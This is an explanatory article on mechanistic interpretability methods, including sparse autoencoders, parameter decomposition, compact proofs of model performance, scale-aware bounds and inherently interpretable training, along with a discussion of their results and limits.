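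Chess is a better test, because AlphaZero learned from games against itself rather than from human games. Schut and colleagues (2023) looked for directions in its activations that distinguished the moves it chose from worse alternatives. They kept a direction only if another network could learn the concept it represented from examples, and if activations from AlphaZero's own games captured that concept better than activations from human games did. Four grandmasters then attempted puzzles based on these concepts, and all four did better on new puzzles after studying AlphaZero's solutions.

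This is encouraging evidence that people can learn some machine concepts, even in a field they have studied for centuries. But four players is a very small sample, and some of the improvement could have come from getting used to the type of puzzle. The researchers also selected concepts for being teachable, so the result can't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. Because the players learned from examples rather than definitions, they might have become better at choosing moves without being able to state the concepts, which they would need to do to write down AlphaZero's algorithm.

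### Useful without being complete

Other researchers think a partial readout is worth having if it helps with a task. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that SAEs have a mixed record because their usefulness depends on the task. People who already know which concept they want to detect or control can usually use simpler tools. In one large comparison, asking a model to discuss a topic worked better than increasing the value of the matching latent. SAEs are more useful for suggesting concepts that people haven't already thought of.

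Their main example is a study of news headlines. Researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selected latents that predicted how much readers engaged, and turned the labels of those latents into hypotheses. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an SAE, and human raters found them more helpful. A wrong label does little harm here, because anyone can check whether headlines with the named property attract more readers.

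This kind of success doesn't require the model to compute with the concept, because the hypothesis is about headlines. "Unknown" means only that nobody had specified the concept beforehand. The labels still consist of ordinary words, so a concept without a good name would still be hard to notice. Peng and colleagues also cite Anthropic's work on rhyme and addition, which does concern how a model computes. In that work, researchers can start from a plausible active latent, but they have to intervene to find out whether it matters.

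Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in March 2025 that it would give SAEs lower priority, partly because they had performed poorly as probes. Later that year, it described a broader pragmatic approach. The team would choose problems that matter for safety, find measurable tasks that stand in for them, and use whichever method worked best, including simple ones such as prompting the model. The team then doesn't have to decide whether models compute with human concepts, because a method that depends on the wrong concepts should do worse on the task. But this approach can only expose mistakes that affect the chosen task. Researchers who still want a full understanding can reply that a method that works on today's models may fail on later ones, and that nobody could predict the failure without knowing the mechanism.

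An earlier online dialogue, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, shows how much the two sides' standards differ. One participant saw recognisable structure, such as a neuron that is active on French text, as a sign that models are understandable. Another replied that a model may have several such neurons, which can't all be doing the same thing. If each does something more specific, the label "French" could leave out most of what makes it useful.

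They also discussed induction heads, which researchers describe as finding an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicting the word that followed it. The participants estimated that a strict version of this description would account for only 10% to 20% of such a head's contribution to the model's predictions. They had a better account of a head in GPT-2 small that makes the model less likely to repeat words. A broad description explained 77% of that head's contribution, and a more specific one explained 30% to 40%.

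The sceptics thought an explanation of a large model would need to account for about 99% of its performance. By their rough calculation, an explanation that captured less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would predict text only as well as GPT-3.5, so it could omit the abilities that made GPT-4 more dangerous. The other side replied that the important differences might be concentrated in a few places, which researchers could study without explaining the rest of the model. Some of the shortfall might also come from the test itself, because replacing one part of a model disturbs the others. But they agreed that it would be very bad if the unexplained half contained a different algorithm.

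## Decomposing weights and bounding what is left out

If the unexplained part of a model could contain a different algorithm, researchers can try to explain more of the model or to prove that the unexplained part has little effect. They are pursuing these aims with four approaches, which are at very different stages of development.

| Approach | Starts from | Produces | Largest model so far |
|---|---|---|---|
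| Parameter decomposition | A model's weights and sample inputs | Simple pieces that add up to the weights | 67 million parameters |
| Compact proofs | A model and an explanation of it | A guaranteed minimum performance | Very small networks, or one layer of a small language model |
| Scale-aware interpretability | A model, a behaviour and an allowed error | A shorter description, with a limit on the effect of the rest | None yet |
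| Interpretable training | Training data, sometimes labelled with concepts | A new model that is easier to explain | 8 billion parameters |

### Splitting the weights

SAEs and transcoders learn new vectors to describe a model's activations, so their latents can fit those activations well without being variables the model uses. Parameter decomposition instead splits the model's weights into pieces, and researchers then work out what each piece does.

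Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition. It treats all the weights as one long vector θ and looks for components *P*₁, *P*₂ and so on that add up to θ. Each component should be simple, and the model should need only a few of them for any one input. The training objective has a term for each requirement:

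loss = MSE(θ, Σ*P*_c) + α *D*(*f*(*x*, θ), *f*(*x*, κ)) + β Σ|λ|^*p*

The first term is the average squared difference between θ and the sum of the components. In the second, κ is the sum of the *k* components that seem to influence the output most on the input *x*, and *D* measures how much the output with κ differs from the original. The third term uses the singular values λ of the active components' matrices, which measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of its independent directions. With *p* below 1, this term favours matrices that act along few directions.

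Parameter decomposition differs from a transcoder mainly in requiring its components to add up to θ. Every combination of these components is a possible setting of the original network's weights. A transcoder can reach a layer's output by a computation the layer itself could not perform, which Olah's Jacobian matching is meant to discourage.

The first version needed a lot of memory, because each component was as large as the whole model, and its results depended heavily on the choice of *k*. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed both problems. They split each matrix into rank-one pieces, each of which reads a single direction of its input and writes a single direction of its output. A small trained network predicts a number *g* between 0 and 1 for each piece, which represents how much of that piece the model needs on the current input. They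 then multiply the piece by

*m* = *g* + (1 − *g*)*r*

where *r* is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with *g* = 1 always stays at full strength, while a piece with *g* = 0 can end up at any strength. The objective is

loss = MSE(*W*, Σ*u*_c*v*_cᵀ) + β₁*D*_all + β₂*D*_layer + β₃Σ*g*^*p*

Here *v*_c is the direction a piece reads and *u*_c the direction it writes. *D*_all is the change in the model's output when the random multipliers apply to every layer, and *D*_layer is the change when they apply to one layer at a time. The last term pushes the predictions towards zero, so a piece counts as needed only if weakening it would change the output.

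Both groups tested their methods on a network that stores five numbers in two hidden dimensions. Its matrix has one column for each number. When only the third number is nonzero, the other four columns are multiplied by zero, so the natural pieces are the individual columns. The components from Braun and colleagues pointed in almost exactly the right directions (average cosine similarity 0.998) but were about 11% too short. With the stochastic method, the cosine similarity was 1.000 and the lengths were within 1% of the correct values.

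Another test network computed 100 simple functions with 50 neurons. Both methods split the matrix leading into the neurons into 100 pieces, one for each function. The first method also split the matrix leading out of them into about 100 pieces. Five months later, Bushnaq and colleagues used the stochastic method and found that this second matrix acts as a single block. They concluded that the earlier decomposition was wrong because of a badly chosen *k*. Although they had designed the network themselves, they had not been sure in advance which answer to expect.

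Parameter decomposition should also be less prone to the splitting of latents that occurs in larger dictionaries. If a layer only applies a linear map, a transcoder can keep gaining sparsity by dividing its inputs ever more finely. A parameter decomposition can't do this, because the additional pieces would no longer add up to the original matrix. When Bushnaq and colleagues inserted a two-dimensional layer that copied its input, their method described the layer with two of the 20 available pieces.

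### Ablating pieces in every combination

A decomposition can add up to the right weights and still be wrong. Suppose a network doubles its input using a single weight of 2, and the data contain only the inputs 1 and 5. Someone could split the weight into 2, 2 and −2, using the first piece only for the input 1, the second only for the input 5, and the third never. The pieces add up to 2, each input needs only one of them, and both outputs are right. But this decomposition describes the network as a lookup table with two entries, when the network actually doubles every number.

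Putting back a supposedly unnecessary piece can expose the mistake. On the input 1, restoring the second piece gives a weight of 4 and an output of 4 instead of 2. In a correct decomposition, removing any combination of unneeded pieces, in whole or in part, should leave the output unchanged.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) give a general version of this example and use a stricter test to rule it out. Random ablations may miss the most damaging combinations, so their method also searches for them during training. They applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 pieces remained in use, and the model needed 205 of them on average at each token position.

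The decomposition reproduces the model less well as the test becomes harder. The last column below shows what share of its training compute the original model had used when it predicted text as well as the decomposition does on each test.

| Pieces used | Prediction loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded pieces at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
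| Only the needed pieces | 2.94 | 12% |

These figures look poor, but GPT-4 fell to about 10% when OpenAI inserted an SAE at one layer, while this decomposition covers every layer except the input and output embeddings. (The comparison is rough, because the two models may have used their training compute with different efficiency.)

Deliberate attacks did far more damage. After 20 steps of searching for the worst combination of pieces judged unneeded, the KL divergence between the decomposed model's predictions and the original's was 0.83, where 0 means identical predictions. After 320 steps it was 40.2, so some combinations of these pieces change the output drastically. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think perfect robustness is the right goal, since an attacker can add up tiny amounts of interference from circuits that are irrelevant in any practical sense. But they can't say how much robustness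 is enough, so it is unclear whether explanations of single inputs will combine into an explanation of the whole model.

They also acknowledge that their graphs show how strongly one piece influences another, but not the function that connects them, so nobody could compute the model's output from a graph alone. The method assumes that a network has separable parts and doesn't use all of them on every input. Researchers still have to look at example texts to find out what a piece does, so the problems with labels remain.

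### Proofs that depend on the explanation

The compact proofs approach starts with an existing explanation of a model and measures how much it helps in proving that the model performs well. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. One can prove a model's exact accuracy by running it on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. This requires no understanding of the model, but the proof is very long.

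An explanation allows a shorter proof. The networks attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Increasing a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, while the order of the numbers hardly matters. A proof can therefore treat many inputs together, but it has to use the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out.

For example, suppose two parts of a network contribute to the margin by which the right answer wins. On some inputs the first contributes 10 and the second 0, and on all others it is the other way round, so the margin is always 10. Someone who doesn't know that the parts are linked has to assume that both could contribute 0 at once, and so can't guarantee that the right answer wins. Knowing about the link lets them guarantee a margin of 10.

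Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. The table shows four of them, with averages over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check simplified inputs with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without using links like the one above | about 2 million | 34.9% |

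The shorter proofs give weaker guarantees because they replace parts of the network with approximations. Among proofs of the same kind, guarantees tended to be stronger for networks that the approximation fitted more closely. The method is therefore useful for testing explanations, since a wrong explanation weakens the guarantee but can't make it false. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to assess the accuracy and simplicity of explanations from any other method.

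However, a weak guarantee doesn't show that an explanation is wrong, as Wu and colleagues cautioned about their proofs for group multiplication. Small errors can add up in a proof even if they mostly cancel in the network. Suppose each layer could double any error it receives and adds an error of 0.01. After ten layers, the proof has to allow for an error of 0.01 × (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 10. Gross and colleagues had this problem within a single layer when they approximated three matrices separately. The worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that such cancellation often has no short explanation.

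People also had to write each proof strategy by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how one could in principle generate a proof from a crosscoder, a dictionary whose latents each describe several layers. This gave a meaningful bound for a single MLP layer of a 33-million-parameter language model, but not for the whole model. Much of the error arose because several latents affected the same neuron. With a training penalty on this overlap, keeping only the strongest latent at each neuron preserved 63% of the reconstruction's performance, compared with 10% without the penalty.

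Even a strong guarantee may leave out the cases that matter most for safety. In the example above, a guaranteed accuracy of 95.3% allows errors on almost 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs. The proof also requires precise definitions of success and of the possible inputs, which nobody has for a language model in ordinary use. And a bound on accuracy may not distinguish between two explanations that predict the same outputs.

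### Limiting the effect of what a readout discards

Suppose again that *r*(*h*) is the readout of an activation *h* and *g*(*h*) is the output the rest of the network computes from it. It would matter much less that activations with the same *r* can differ in *g* if someone could prove that

|*g*(*h* + *u*) − *g*(*h*)| ≤ ε

for every realistic change *u* that leaves the readout the same. The readout would still be incomplete, but nothing it left out could move the output by more than ε.

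In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (February 2026) proposed a research agenda for showing that changes confined to the discarded part of a description cannot shift a chosen observable *X* by more than ε. The observable could be task performance or a measure of some dangerous behaviour.

The proposed method is modelled on renormalisation, a set of methods physicists use to describe a system at a coarser scale. A physicist might replace a block of neighbouring atoms with their average, then work out which properties of the blocks still affect large-scale measurements. For a network, the method would take a set of features, a cutoff between coarse and fine detail, one or more observables, and an allowed error. It would return a smaller set of features in order of relevance, with a bound on the influence of the features left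 out.

Such a bound would measure how much the discarded part can change the output, which reconstruction scores do not. In the earlier example with two coordinates, one equal to 10 or −10 and the other to 1 or −1, keeping only the first explains about 99% of the variance. If the output equals the second coordinate, the discarded part can change it by 2, which is its entire range. If the output is the first coordinate plus a hundredth of the second, the discarded part can change it by only 0.02. The variance explained is the same in both cases, but ε differs by a factor of 100.

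Nobody has yet achieved this bound for a language model. Greenspan and colleagues don't claim that networks are renormalisable in the strict sense used in physics, and they expect the first rigorous results in toy models. They think a probabilistic version of the bound is more achievable than one that holds in every case. The agenda assumes that networks have natural scales at which fine detail stops mattering, but some networks may not. Researchers also have to define *X*, and if *X* is the output of a probe for deception, the guarantee is only as reliable as the probe. Even if ε is small, researchers could still misinterpret the features they kept.

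Existing guarantees are much narrower. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) proved upper limits on the difference between a layer and its transcoder, or between an activation and its SAE reconstruction. The limits hold for every activation in a region around those produced by a sentence and its paraphrases. In GPT-2, both the proved limits and the largest differences found by attacks grew in later layers, so loose proofs don't fully explain the growth in the limits.

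Paraphrases were a practical concern because, in the worst layer of GPT-2, replacing one word with a synonym left an SAE with only about eight or nine of its 20 strongest latents. In one example, a request about cultivating a pathogen activated latents for the biological sense of "culture", but a slight rewording activated latents about workplaces. Retraining one SAE with the proof in mind lowered its proved limit by about 90%, but the guarantee of staying the same still covered only two or three of the top 20 latents. Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-token prediction after 21% of the single-word replacements. The method works one layer at a time, because current verification tools can't handle a whole language model.

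*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an attention head keeps its role when its input changes slightly. The researchers examined two heads in GPT-2 small that earlier work had credited with finding repeated names. For a very small range of changes, they could certify that one head would keep attending most to the same token on all 60 test sentences, but they could certify this for the other head on only one sentence. Someone who looked only at the original sentences could easily have missed this difference.

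The certified changes are tiny, however. Zhang and colleagues estimate that even changes two to four times as large would span only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the certificate doesn't cover replacing a single word. The method has been applied to models as large as GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, but its results beyond the first layer depend partly on error estimates obtained by sampling.

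### Training networks to be easier to explain

Researchers can also avoid some of these difficulties by forcing most of a language model's weights to be zero during training. Each part of such a model connects to only a few others, so there are fewer paths to follow. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), from OpenAI, reports that for a set of simple tasks, the circuits in these models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar prediction loss. Each circuit could do its task alone, and removing it from the full network severely damaged performance on that task.

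*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) goes further and tries to explain each remaining weight. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights are interpretable on their own, far more than in ordinary models. In an ordinary model, one weight can contribute differently to many circuits, so an explanation found on one kind of text may not hold on another. Sparse training is meant to reduce this problem.

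The 16-fold figure compares models that predict text about equally well, so it doesn't show how much extra size or training the sparse model needed to reach that level. The 2026 paper says only that sparse models retain "some" ability to model language. Explaining a sparse model also doesn't explain the models people already use. OpenAI's researchers therefore trained some sparse models together with "bridges", linear maps that translate between the activations of a sparse model and those of an existing dense one. A mixture of sparse and dense layers can then still predict text well. But a transcoder also achieves good predictions on ordinary text, and such predictions don't guarantee that the two models work the same way.

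Another objection to every method that starts from weights is that knowing exactly what a computation does to its inputs doesn't tell us what it means for safety unless we also know what the inputs represent. The same weights that check brackets using rule A's running count could check whether a bank account is ever overdrawn, if the two symbols stood for equal deposits and withdrawals. Similarly, a part of a language model that makes detailed instructions more likely would be useful for recipes but dangerous for requests about pathogens.

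This objection is right, but current methods don't rely on weights alone. Parameter decomposition uses text to learn which pieces the model needs, and researchers read examples to interpret them. This answers the objection, but it makes the results depend on the tested inputs again. If the examples include recipes but no requests about pathogens, researchers might describe a piece correctly and still miss the danger.

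In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) instead connect their eight-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, to human concepts during training. They built a system that labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with over 33,000 concepts. They then added a module, between the main network and its output layer, that represents each concept as a direction. The score for each possible token is an exact sum of contributions from the labelled concepts, an "unknown" part, and a remainder. A user can strengthen or weaken a concept by changing its contribution.

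Making the model interpretable seems to reduce its capability only modestly. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score was within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models that had used roughly 2 to 16 times as much training compute. That gap reflects both the interpretable design and less training, so it is more informative to compare models trained with and without the concept module. Madsen and colleagues did this over a thousandfold range of compute and found that the module reduced performance slightly, by an amount that did not grow with scale. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the module accounted for 4% of the parameters.

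However, the exact sum covers only the last step, from concepts to output. The main network still computes which concepts apply in ordinary layers, which need the same kind of explanation as any other model's. The concepts also come from labels on human text, so anything the labels can't express has to go into the unknown part or the remainder. Madsen and colleagues found that larger models routed more of their predictions through the concepts. This makes the readout more complete, but the number for a concept such as "medicine" could still carry information that its label doesn't describe.
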